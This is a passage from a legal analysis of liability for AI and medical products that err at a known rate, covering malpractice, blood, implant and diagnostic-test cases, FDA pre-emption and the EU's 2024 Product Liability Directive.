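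This sympathy is not obviously rational. If half of a tool's alarms are real, an alarm about a brain bleed is a strong reason to spend five more minutes on the scan, so that figure could just as easily count against the radiologist. The 1% figure is hard to interpret unless we know how common bleeds are. If one scan in 100 shows a bleed, a useless tool that clears every scan would also be wrong about 1% of the scans it clears.

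The participants read short summaries, heard no experts and did not deliberate. They also judged the doctor, not the maker of the AI, so the study does not show how a jury would treat a provider that disclosed its error rate. But an expert witness could explain the figures better than one line in a summary.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) studied treatment decisions instead of missed findings. The researchers asked 2,560 laypeople in the US and Germany and 248 German physicians to rate, on a seven-point scale, a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, American laypeople rated the doctor 5.45 for accepting the advice and 4.74 for rejecting it. The German physicians, who resemble the court-appointed experts German judges rely on, also rated the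 doctor higher for accepting it (6.03 against 5.31). When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, accepting or rejecting the advice made little difference to the ratings. The survey dates from 2023 and 2024, and views of AI may have changed since.

### Is a human check enough?

Deployers often respond to a known error rate by having a person review the outputs. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, shows why this can fail. The radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI, but between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality.

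If a tool misses one tumour in ten and its users then miss 20.7% to 33.0% of those, they will overlook about 2% to 3% of all tumours from the tool's errors alone. That is roughly the share the radiologists missed without AI. A hospital that relies on the users' review to catch nearly every error overestimates that precaution.

Reading a scan twice may reduce a radiologist's risk of being found liable. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a 2026 follow-up in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. About 75% held the radiologist liable after a single reading of the scan, compared with 53% after two. A hospital has to weigh the time a second reading takes against the misses it prevents.

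Deployers also have duties beyond having a reviewer check for errors. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) advises companies to test, monitor and audit chatbots that deal with consumers, especially in regulated fields such as health care and finance. A deployer knows its customers and documents, so it can often measure the error rate in its own use better than the provider can.

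### Blaming the machine

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars both providers and deployers from arguing in their defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the rule took effect on 1 January 2026.

The argument would have relied on an old doctrine under which an independent and unforeseeable event can break the chain of causation between a careless act and an injury. The Assembly's analysis called AB 316 "largely preemptive" because no court had tested the defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cites only a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.

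Claimants under the bill must still prove every element of their case, so TechNet, a trade group, was wrong to object that it would amount to strict liability. In the example of the untested navigation software, the pedestrian would still have to prove the flaw in design or testing. The final text also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

The argument that AB 316 forbids may be hard to distinguish from those it permits. Instead of claiming that its chatbot acted autonomously, a provider could claim that nobody could have foreseen the chatbot's answer. A known error rate weakens that claim too, since the provider had foreseen errors of that kind. AB 316 will probably matter more for AI agents that take unexpected actions than for classifiers with a measured rate of misses.

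### Lawyers and invented cases

Most court cases about users' failure to check AI outputs have involved lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. Judge Kevin Castel accepted that lawyers may use AI, but he fined the two and their firm $5,000 because they had abandoned their duty to check and then stood by the fake decisions after others questioned them.

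The penalties later grew. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, although only one of them had used ChatGPT. The others had put their names to the filings without checking them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were fabricated. He said he had not known that AI could invent them. The court held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file.

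Courts sanction lawyers who cite fake cases for breaching duties to the court, not for negligence, but the cost-benefit formula also supports checking citations. If looking up a case costs $10 of a lawyer's time and a fake one costs the client and the court $10,000, checking is worthwhile whenever more than one citation in 1,000 is false. The lawyers' rule is stricter, since it would apply even if the rate were one in a million. It can apply to each error regardless of the rate because looking up a citation settles whether the case exists, whereas a radiologist who looks again at a scan gets only a second opinion, which may also be wrong.

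The duty to check extends beyond the person who used the AI. In *Noland*, the court refused to make the lawyer who used AI pay the other side's costs, partly because the opposing lawyers had not noticed the fabrications either.

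## How has the law treated medical products that fail at a known rate?

Judges dealt with unavoidable errors in medical products long before companies sold diagnostic classifiers. Doctors had known since the 1940s that blood transfusions could transmit hepatitis, but for decades no test could identify infected blood. Hospitals kept giving transfusions because many patients would have died without them, and a fairly predictable share of recipients fell ill.

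### Infected blood

Frances Cunningham sued an Illinois hospital over hepatitis that she said came from blood it gave her as a patient in May 1960. The hospital argued that nobody could have detected the virus. In *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970), the Illinois Supreme Court held that this was "of absolutely no moment". Courts had already held grocers liable for bad meat in sealed tins and restaurants liable for bad clams, though neither could have inspected the food and still sold it. The judges thought that allowing the hospital's defence would turn strict liability back into negligence.

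The hospital also argued that it had provided a service. New York's highest court had accepted that argument by four votes to three in *Perlmutter v. Beth David Hospital* (1954), reasoning that people go to a hospital for treatment, not to buy blood. The Illinois judges called this unrealistic when the hospital charges for the blood.

About 25 state legislatures had already protected hospitals from strict liability for infected blood, and Illinois did the same with a statute that took effect in July 1971. Nearly every state eventually passed a blood-shield statute, which typically classes the supply of blood as a service, so the patient has to prove negligence. Legislators feared that liability for undetectable infections would make blood scarce or expensive. The statutes left the cost of infections with patients, including thousands of people with haemophilia who contracted HIV from clotting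 products in the 1980s. In 1998 Congress set up a fund to pay many of them or their families $100,000 each, without proof of fault.

Some lawyers wanted a middle course. Oldham (1972), in *Strict Product Liability*, argued that a hospital should not be liable for an infection if it could show that it had taken reasonable care to choose healthy donors. This would have moved the burden of proof to the hospital, but patients would still have borne the loss from infections that reasonable care could not prevent.

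English law had no blood-shield statute. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the EU's 1985 product liability directive into British law, makes a producer liable without fault for a defective product, meaning one less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), the High Court applied the Act to the claims of 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Scientists identified the virus in 1988, and routine screening began in England and Wales in September 1991. The blood authorities argued that until screening began, the public could expect only that the authorities had taken every reasonable precaution.

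The judge, Michael Burton, refused to consider whether the risk was avoidable, because doing so would soon turn the case into a trial about negligence. He called the infected bags of blood "non-standard" products, meaning that they differed from what the producer intended. For such products, the main question was whether the public accepted that a proportion of the units would be bad. Doctors knew about the hepatitis risk but had not told the public, so patients were entitled to expect clean blood.

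The 1985 directive also gives producers a defence if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Burton confined this to defects that nobody knew about. Once a producer knows that some bags of blood carry a virus, it cannot use the defence, even if it has no way to tell which ones. On this reasoning, a company that knows its chatbot fabricates answers could not use the defence, even if it cannot predict which answers will be false.

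The same judgment also gives the chatbot company a good argument. If the issue is whether the public accepts that some units will be bad, a notice under every answer is much better evidence of acceptance than knowledge shared among doctors. A single answer, unlike a bag of blood, is also probably not a separate product.

(The infections were not entirely irreducible either. Burton found that, even if avoidability had mattered, the authorities could have reduced them sooner, by screening earlier and by using indirect tests that looked for signs of liver disease or of past infection with another hepatitis virus. American blood banks had begun using both kinds of indirect test in 1986.)

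### Comment k

The Illinois hospital had also relied on comment k, a note to § 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* about products that are "quite incapable of being made safe for their intended and ordinary use". Its main example is the early rabies vaccine, which could cause serious harm but was worth giving because rabies kills almost everyone who develops it. Such a product is neither defective nor unreasonably dangerous if the maker prepares it properly and supplies adequate directions and warnings.

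The Illinois judges held that comment k covers only pure products. A properly made vaccine carries the same small risk in every dose, while an infected bag of blood contains a contaminant. A classifier's irreducible errors are closer to the vaccine's risk, because every copy carries the same risk and nobody can predict whom it will harm.

Courts disagree about how much comment k protects. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court applied it to all prescription drugs. Judges in many other states decide drug by drug, and the maker usually has to show that the benefits outweighed the risks and that no safer design was available. The 1998 Restatement is more favorable to makers, since it treats the design of a prescription drug or device as defective only if no reasonable doctor who knew its risks and benefits would prescribe it to any class of patients. Under this rule,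 which few courts have adopted, a drug that harms most patients but helps one small group does not have a defective design.

The law protects makers of unavoidably unsafe products only if they warn of the risk, even when harm is very rare. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a 39-year-old man in Montana caught polio after taking an oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic. The chance of this was less than one in a million for adults. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the vaccine could be an unavoidably unsafe product but held that the maker should have made sure he was warned of the risk. His chance of catching polio without the vaccine was about as small, so a reasonable person could have chosen to take the vaccine or refuse it.

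Under the learned intermediary rule, makers of prescription drugs can normally satisfy their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. The Ninth Circuit did not apply the rule in *Davis* because no doctor had weighed the risk for each person in the vaccination queue.

Congress later found another way to pay for the harm that vaccines cause at a known rate, by spreading the cost across everyone who gets vaccinated. Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, a fund compensates people with recognised vaccine injuries without proof of a defect. A tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents finances the fund. In return, the Act bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011).

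### Pacemakers that might fail

Boston Scientific discovered that the batteries in some of its pacemakers could run down early without warning. Patients could not wait to find out whether theirs were affected, and the company offered free replacements. Two German patients had their pacemakers replaced, and the hospitals destroyed the old ones without examining them. The patients' health insurers sued for the cost of the surgery but could not prove that either pacemaker would have failed.

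In *Boston Scientific v AOK Sachsen-Anhalt* (2015), the EU Court of Justice held that if pacemakers in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective without proof that each one has the defect. The Court relied on the vulnerability of the patients and on the devices' "abnormal potential for damage". The cost of replacement surgery counts as damage from personal injury if the surgery is necessary to restore the safety that patients are entitled to expect. One patient had a defibrillator replaced when switching off one function might have fixed the fault, and the Court left it to the German judges to decide whether that would have been enough.

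The ruling set no numerical threshold for an abnormal risk. Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015), in *Can a normally functioning medical device be a defective product?*, expected patients to try to extend the ruling to products such as children's cochlear implants, which rarely kill anyone when they fail. West (2015), in *Defective Products*, read it as limited to products with unusual functions, vulnerable users and an abnormally high potential for damage. West's narrower reading fits the Court's reasoning better, because nearly every step of that reasoning refers to those features.

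### Hips and the revision statistics

Boston Scientific had itself announced a fault in its devices. When a maker denies that its product fails too often, patients have to prove that it does. Three British cases about artificial hips show how hard that can be, even with a national registry of joint operations.

Anthony Wilkes, a builder who weighed 123 kilograms, received a DePuy artificial hip in January 2007. Its steel stem snapped three years later while he was walking. DePuy had sold nearly 133,000 stems of that series and knew of 26 complaints of fracture, or about 0.02%. (The judgment gives 0.195%, which is ten times too high.) For Wilkes's size and type of stem there were four complaints in 10,275 sales, or about 0.04%, but four cases are too few to show that it fractured more often than the rest.

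In the High Court's *Wilkes v Depuy International Ltd* (2016), Gary Hickinbottom disagreed with much of Burton's approach. He reasoned that safety is relative, because no effective medical product is free of risk, and that a court should balance the potential benefits against the risks. It could also be relevant whether the maker could easily have removed the risk, what it told surgeons and whether regulators had approved the product. The stem had survived 10 million loading cycles in a test harsher than the standard required, and its instructions listed fatigue failure as a known complication, with a higher risk for heavy patients and manual workers. DePuy won the case. Crown Office Chambers' *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited* (2016), a note by the chambers of DePuy's barrister, called the decision "seminal", but the decision did not overrule Burton's, because both men were trial judges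 in the same court.

The neck of the stem had a thread that helped to stop ceramic heads from cracking, but Wilkes had a metal head, so the thread did not help him. A design that serves many kinds of patient can expose some of them to risks from features that benefit only others, and the same is true of general-purpose software.

The High Court's *Gee & Ors v Depuy International Ltd* (2018) concerned 312 people with the Pinnacle Ultamet, a DePuy artificial hip in which a metal ball moves against a metal lining. The metal sheds tiny particles, and some patients react badly and need an operation to replace some or all of the parts. The judge, Geraldine Andrews, held that shedding particles was not in itself a defect, because every artificial hip does so. The patients therefore had to show that the Ultamet was materially more likely to fail within ten years than a comparable hip.

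The claimants relied on registry data that gave a ten-year revision rate of 13.98% for the Ultamet, against 4.18% for hips with a metal ball and a polyethylene lining. Andrews found the comparison unreliable for several reasons. One was that four surgeons had implanted about a tenth of the Ultamets but accounted for almost a fifth of the revisions. Their ten-year rate was about 26%, compared with 13% for everyone else. Allowing for these surgeons alone would have reduced the Ultamet's overall rate to between 10% and 11%.

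In April 2010 the British regulator advised doctors to monitor patients with metal-on-metal hips, and alarming press reports followed. The five-year revision rate was 2.85% in the data up to then and 5.25% in the five years after. Some surgeons operated on patients with mild symptoms as a precaution. Doctors monitored patients with polyethylene linings less closely, so they probably missed some failures among them. Patients with the Ultamet, a metal-on-metal hip, may also have been younger and more active, and activity wears out any hip faster.

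These objections are sound, but even 10% is more than twice 4.18%, so the effects that nobody could measure would have had to be large to explain the difference. The result depended heavily on who bore the burden of proof. American juries in cases over the Pinnacle metal-on-metal hip were much less sympathetic to DePuy. A Dallas jury awarded six patients more than $1 billion in December 2016, and the judge later cut the award by about half.

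The UK Supreme Court's *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics Ltd* (2022) concerned the MITCH–Accolade, a metal-on-metal hip that John Hastings received in 2009. The parties agreed that it was defective if it was more than trivially worse than the other kinds of hip he could have had. Official guidance treated a ten-year revision rate of 10% or less as the benchmark for the best hips. The MITCH–Accolade's rate in the registry was 23.2%, but it fell to 14.3% without two surgeons who had unusually many revisions, one of whom had revised 10 of his 18 hips.

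With those surgeons excluded, the range of statistical uncertainty (the 95% confidence interval) ran from 9.8% to 20.7%. Under the guidance, a hip met the benchmark if its interval included 10%, so this one just passed. That rule favours products with little data. A hip that had failed in 15 of 100 patients would pass because its interval is wide, while one that had failed in 1,100 of 10,000 would not. The rule also requires much stronger evidence that a hip exceeds the benchmark than the ordinary civil standard does. A judge with no prior view about the rate, and only the 14.3% and its interval to go on, should have put the probability that it exceeded 10% at roughly 97%.

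The trial judge, Colin Tyre, also had evidence that patients with this hip were more often young, active and male than hip patients in general, and that publicity had led surgeons to operate sooner. Hastings had also agreed that the statistics did not reliably show a rate above the benchmark. He relied instead on surgeons' concerns, official safety alerts and the withdrawal of the hip from the market. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the decision against him, because the alerts were based on earlier revision figures that the later analysis had undermined.

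| Case | Product | Recorded failures | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkes | C-Stem | About 0.02% of stems, by complaints received | Official fatigue standard; risks weighed against benefits | Not defective |
| Gee | Pinnacle Ultamet | 13.98% revised in ten years | 4.18% with a polyethylene lining | Defect not proved |
| Hastings | MITCH–Accolade | 23.2% revised in ten years, or 14.3% without two surgeons | 10% benchmark | Defect not proved |

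The Supreme Court also summarised two rules about timing. A court judges a product by the level of safety that the public was entitled to expect when the maker supplied it. The court can use everything learned since then to decide whether the product reached that level. A maker of diagnostic software therefore does not have to match later models, but a later study may show that its software was defective when supplied. Because the standard is what people are entitled to expect, not what they actually expect, it is harder for a maker to benefit from low expectations.

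### Wrong test results

Diagnostic tests are the medical products most like a classifier, since their only output is an answer. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative. Neither figure gives the chance that a particular positive result is wrong, because that also depends on how common the condition is.

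Suppose a prenatal blood test has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99.9% for a disorder that affects one pregnancy in 4,000. Among 400,000 pregnancies, the test will flag 99 of the 100 affected ones and about 400 healthy ones. About four out of five positive results will be false, although the company could truthfully advertise the test as 99.9% accurate.

In January 2022 the *New York Times* reported that positive results from prenatal tests for a group of rare genetic disorders were wrong about 85% of the time. Women then sued Natera and other testing companies, mainly under consumer protection law, arguing that the companies had advertised the tests as reliable without explaining how often a positive result would be wrong. In 2023 a federal judge in California let some of the claims against Natera proceed. The women had to allege that the company had misled them about the rate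 of false positives. A false positive alone was not enough, but they did not have to show that a better test existed.

Medical tests that miss a condition have led to negligence claims. In *Curlender v. Bio-Science Laboratories* (1980), laboratories had told a California couple that they did not carry the gene for Tay-Sachs disease, and their daughter was born with it. The appeals court let the daughter's claim go ahead. The complaint alleged that a leading expert had already told the laboratories that their procedures were substantially inaccurate. Without an allegation like this, or evidence of an error such as a mixed-up sample, a missed condition may simply be one of the false negatives expected from the test's sensitivity.

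The largest awards have gone to people who had serious treatment because of a wrong result. In the late 1990s, doctors at the University of Washington diagnosed a rare cancer in Jennifer Rufer, who was 22, because a blood test made by Abbott kept giving positive results for a hormone that such tumours produce. She had chemotherapy, a hysterectomy and surgery on a lung, but she had never had cancer. Antibodies in her blood had caused the false results. In 2001 a jury awarded her and her husband about $16 million against Abbott and the university.

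Rufer's doctors had repeated the test many times, but something in her blood caused the error, so each repeat went wrong in the same way. A different company's test would probably have revealed the mistake. Software errors often recur in the same way too, so a deployer learns little about whether an output is right by running the same program again.

A patient frightened by a false test result may recover no damages if it caused no physical harm. In *R.J. v. Humana of Florida* (1995), a man had lived for well over a year with a false diagnosis of HIV. The Florida Supreme Court held that he could not recover for emotional distress alone, but that harm from unnecessary treatment could support a claim.

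Glucose monitors take several readings a day, or one every few minutes, so some are certain to be wrong. A claimant has to distinguish an error caused by a fault from normal variation. LifeScan, then part of Johnson & Johnson, sold a meter that could show an error message instead of "HI" when blood sugar was dangerously high. In 2000 it pleaded guilty to federal charges and paid $60 million, and it also settled a class action by customers. LifeScan had known about this specific defect and kept it from regulators, so nobody needed to argue about the meter's overall accuracy.

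In November 2025 Abbott warned that about 3 million of its Libre 3 sensors might give falsely low readings. A user who believes such a reading may eat sugar unnecessarily or skip insulin they need. Abbott had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected, and it traced the problem to one production line. A user whose sensor came from that line can point to a manufacturing defect, but a user who gets an equally wrong reading from a sensor made on another line has a much harder case.

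### Does a regulator's approval protect the maker?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides how much error it will accept from many of these products. One of its rules for glucose sensors that can control an insulin pump requires good evidence that more than 87% of readings fall within 20% of the true value, so a sensor can meet the rule even if about one reading in eight is off by more than 20%. A 1976 federal statute bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. Whether the statute pre-empts (displaces) a patient's state-law claim depends mainly on how the device reached the market.

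Most devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a pacemaker that had failed and left her needing emergency surgery. The Supreme Court allowed her claims, reasoning that the 510(k) process compares devices and does not establish that either is safe. The FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours on the full premarket approval it requires for the riskiest devices.

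In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter with full approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had burst in a patient's artery. The US Supreme Court held that federal law pre-empted the patient's state-law claims. Justice Antonin Scalia argued that the FDA weighs a device's benefits and harms for everyone who might use it, whereas a jury sees only the person the device injured, and "the patients who reaped those benefits are not represented in court". His reasoning favours judging a device by its failure rate rather than by a single failure, provided that an expert body has reviewed that rate.

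FDA approval can leave patients with no claim when a device fails more often than expected. By 2007, 2.3% of Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads, which connect a defibrillator to the heart, had failed within 30 months, compared with 0.9% of an earlier model. In 2010 the Eighth Circuit held that the patients' claims were pre-empted because the FDA had fully approved the leads. Medtronic still paid $268 million to settle the litigation. Under the *Boston Scientific* ruling, an EU court could have treated every lead as defective and made Medtronic pay for necessary replacements.

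*Riegel* still allows claims that the maker broke federal requirements, for example by selling a unit that did not match the approved design. Software seldom departs from its design in this way, so a claim about an update would be more promising. The FDA can now approve in advance a plan for how an AI device may change, including the tests each new version must pass. A maker that released an update without running those tests would be breaking a federal requirement.

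The FDA reviews new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices through its de novo route and usually sets special rules for everything of the same type. The glucose sensor rule and the classification for LumineticsCore both began this way in 2018. LumineticsCore, then called IDx-DR, is an AI system that looks for eye damage in people with diabetes without a doctor interpreting the image. In its trial, it found 87.4% of patients with more than mild damage and cleared 89.5% of those without it. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 patients had more than mild damage, the system would miss about 25 of them and wrongly flag about 84 of the others.

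The Supreme Court has not decided whether FDA authorization through the de novo route pre-empts state-law claims. A maker can argue that the FDA has examined the device's error rate and set specific requirements for the device, so a state jury that demanded fewer misses would be adding to those requirements. A patient can answer that the requirements are a minimum and that de novo review is much less thorough than full approval. The maker's argument is strongest where the requirements set a numerical standard, as they do for glucose sensors. The company that developed LumineticsCore took out malpractice insurance and said it accepted responsibility for the system's mistakes, rather than relying on pre-emption alone.

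Under *Lohr*, makers of devices that went through the FDA's 510(k) process are generally open to claims under state law. This covers the great majority of devices on the FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices, which had passed 1,200 by mid-2025. Compliance with FDA rules is then only evidence in the maker's favour. Draft FDA guidance of January 2025 recommends that makers of AI devices report performance for different groups of patients, along with the uncertainty in each figure. A patient from a group in which a device misses many cases could use those figures to argue for a different threshold or a clearer warning.

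FDA regulation may also help patients prove that software is a product. Evans and Pasquale, in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, point out that the agency can regulate medical products but not medical services. If it regulates a diagnostic program, it has decided that the program is a device, and they expect state courts to defer to that decision. The argument is persuasive but not conclusive, since a state court could accept the FDA's classification for regulatory purposes and still apply its own definition in tort.

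Under a 2016 statute, software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment to a doctor can fall outside FDA regulation if the doctor can independently review the basis for the recommendation. Software that analyses medical images is regulated either way. Evans and Pasquale read the statute as letting the FDA regulate a "black box" recommender but not one that shows the basis for its recommendations. Their argument concerns draft guidance from 2019, which the FDA finalised in 2022 and relaxed in January 2026. If they are right, a developer whose software shows this basis may avoid both FDA regulation and strict liability. Doctors would then carry more of the risk and need enough time to check the basis for each recommendation.

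### What carries over to general-purpose software

A general-purpose chatbot usually has no approved medical use, because the FDA looks at what a maker intends its product to do, and chatbot companies tell people not to rely on their products for medical decisions. The provider therefore cannot argue that the device statute pre-empts state-law claims. Scalia's reason for trusting an agency over a jury doesn't apply either, since no agency has weighed the chatbot's benefits against its errors.

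Comment k is a poor fit for a different reason. Its central case is a person who accepts a small risk to avoid a much larger one. Someone who asks a chatbot about rabies symptoms where there is no doctor is in roughly that position, but someone who could have phoned a pharmacist for the same information is not. A court would have to weigh benefits and risks separately for each kind of use, which it seldom has to do for a vaccine.

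Drug makers can leave it to a physician to pass on a warning and decide whether the risk suits the patient. The people in the queue in *Davis* had no physician to do this, and neither do most chatbot users, so the provider has to warn them directly and clearly enough for them to decide for themselves. Software that summarises records for a hospital does have a doctor between it and the patient, but a doctor who relies on the summary can't judge its reliability for a particular patient as well as they can judge whether a drug is suitable.

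*Boston Scientific* could apply to software on which a vulnerable person's life depends, such as a program that controls an insulin pump. Every copy has the same fault, so a patient could claim before the pump gave a wrong dose. The damages might be small, however, if the maker can correct the program remotely and nobody needs surgery, much as switching off one function might have been enough for the defibrillator.

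The hip cases may be the most discouraging for claimants. The patients had a registry that recorded most hip operations in the country, and they still could not prove their case. No registry records chatbot errors, and the provider holds most of the logs. Publicity and users who ask obscure questions would distort user reports, much as publicity and surgeons with unusual results distorted the revision rates.

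The MITCH–Accolade was on sale only briefly, so there was little data about it, and Tyre would not rely on evidence about metal-on-metal hips in general to fill the gap. A provider may replace a chatbot model within a year, and a claimant who can find studies only of the previous version could meet the same objection. The claimant could answer that a provider can test a retired model on thousands of questions if it has kept a copy, which nobody can do with a withdrawn hip.

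## What does the EU's new Product Liability Directive change?

The European rulings on infected blood, pacemakers and artificial hips were based on the EU's 1985 directive, which does not mention software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces it. Member states must write the new rules into their own law by 9 December 2026, and may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the directive except where it gives them a choice.

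The new rules apply to products launched on or after 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products launched after that day, while the 1985 directive continued to cover only those launched before it, so a product launched on the day itself fell under neither. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May by changing "9 December" to "8 December". Many summaries repeat the original error.

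A chatbot launched in the EU in November 2026 falls under the old 1985 directive, so a person it injures in 2028 may first have to argue that this directive covers software at all. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one, even if the change comes from an update or an AI system's continued learning. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases or changes the danger. A security patch would not qualify, but an unplanned update that lets a chatbot order medicines probably would. Providers replace their models so often that the old directive should matter less every year.

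### Who pays, and for which losses

Article 4 lists software as a product. The recitals, which explain the directive's reasons, add that this applies whether the customer installs the software or uses it over the internet. For injury claims in the EU, this settles whether software is a good, a product or a service, a question American courts still argue over. Software supplied free is also covered if it is supplied as part of a business.

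Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian consultant about to release his first app, doubts that the exemption would cover a free tool on a company's website. He is probably right, since the exemption depends on the business context, not the price.

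The main defendant is the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops the product, has somebody else develop it or sells it under their own name. The hardware chain whose shopping assistant gave the wiring advice that led to a neighbour being burned is the assistant's manufacturer, and OpenAI, whose model the assistant is built on, is the manufacturer of a component. If the assistant counts as defective, the neighbour can claim full compensation from either company. OpenAI is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the chain's design or instructions. The two companies can still decide by contract which of them ultimately bears the cost.

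If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, or, if there is neither, the company that stores and ships the product. A distributor is liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

Most deployers are not liable under the directive. In Januschewsky's example, a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer and remains liable under the older rules. But the definition of manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a hospital that trains its own tumour detector could be liable without fault once it uses the detector on patients.

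Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| To people | Death, injury and medically recognised harm to mental health | Harm to mental health that is not medically recognised |
| To property | Most property, including a laptop used for both work and leisure | The defective product itself, and things used only for work |
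| To data | Destruction or corruption of private data | Data used for work, even partly |
| To finances | Losses that follow from the harms above, such as lost wages | Purely financial loss |

The new directive removes the 500-euro threshold for property damage. It also no longer lets member states cap what one producer pays for a series of identical injuries, as Germany had done at 85 million euros. Both changes matter for statistical errors, because one flaw in a popular program can do small damage to thousands of people.

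The directive covers the loss when an AI agent deletes a family's photographs, unless a free backup restores them, but not the money lost when an agent orders 40 kilos of unwanted onions. According to ActuIA, firms that sell agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

Mental health is the least settled of these categories. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) notes that nobody yet knows which conditions will qualify or what medical evidence courts will require. The answers will largely determine whether European families can bring claims like the American ones over chatbots and suicide.

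### The safety people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. The first test comes almost unchanged from the 1985 directive. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning after release.

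This list does not include an error rate, a reasonable alternative design or the cost of precautions. Unlike many American claimants, a European claimant therefore does not have to prove that anyone could have built a better product. California confines its consumer-expectations test to matters of everyday experience, but the 2024 Directive has no such limit. The judge decides what the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what the injured person expected.

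Some of the directive's text favours judging each error on its own. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. Read alone, this recital comes close to imposing liability for every harmful output. Under Article 7, courts must also consider any failure of a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage". The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and a program that looks for tumours has a similar purpose.

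However, both passages form part of a test of the whole product, so a court must consider such a failure but need not treat it as decisive. A better product on the market also doesn't by itself make an older one defective. Every smoke alarm misses some fires, so a judge deciding what the public may demand will eventually have to decide how many misses are acceptable. The English judges in the infected blood and hip stem cases interpreted almost the same words differently. One refused to consider whether anyone could have avoided the risk, and the other weighed risks against benefits. The new text does not choose between them, but recital 2 leans towards the first, since it describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly.

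Whether an irreducible error counts as a defect probably depends on the task. People know that doctors miss tumours, so they can hardly demand that a program find them all, but they can demand that a program multiply correctly. If this is right, such an error is usually not a defect when the public accepts that the task is uncertain, but may well be one otherwise.

Warnings are part of a product's presentation, which counts in deciding whether the product is defective, but recital 31 rules out making a defective product safe by "listing all conceivable side effects". The recital also treats reasonable misuse as foreseeable, including misuse caused by a lack of concentration. A notice that a chatbot's answers may be wrong could still influence what people may expect of it, but would not settle whether it is defective.

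The 2024 Directive changes the date at which a product is judged more than it changes the test. The English courts judged hip implants by what people could expect when the manufacturer supplied them. Under the Directive, if the manufacturer keeps control of the product, the relevant date is when that control ends, and being able to supply updates is enough to count as control. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), states in its official reasons that if the manufacturer still has control when the harm occurs, the product is judged as of that moment.

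Suppose a program that misses 10% of tumours is as good as any in 2027, and the provider is still running it unchanged in 2031, when the ordinary program misses 4%. A patient harmed in 2031 may hold the program to what people can expect in 2031. One better rival would not be enough for her to win, but by then the whole field is better. Consumer contract law probably judges expectations as of the start of a subscription, so the software may have to meet a higher standard in an injury claim than under the contract.

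### An error that nobody could prevent

Article 11 gives manufacturers a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A provider that has measured its program's rate of misses has already discovered them, so the defence does not apply even if no method exists for preventing any of them. The English judge in the infected blood case read the 1985 version of the defence in the same way.

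A manufacturer can therefore avoid liability for an irreducible error only if the product is still as safe as people may expect, and so not defective. If the product is defective, the state-of-knowledge defence will not help.

The defence is judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so what the company knew is irrelevant. A company that never tested its chatbot on children's medicines cannot plead ignorance if any competent laboratory could have run the test. Unlike the American proposal on known defects, this defence gives companies no reason to avoid testing.

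The defence might still cover a kind of failure that no researcher had described, such as a newly found type of harmless phrase that makes a model give dangerous advice. That protection would probably not last, because the defence also depends on what was known while the product was under the manufacturer's control. A provider that keeps running the model after others publish the weakness should therefore lose the defence for later injuries.

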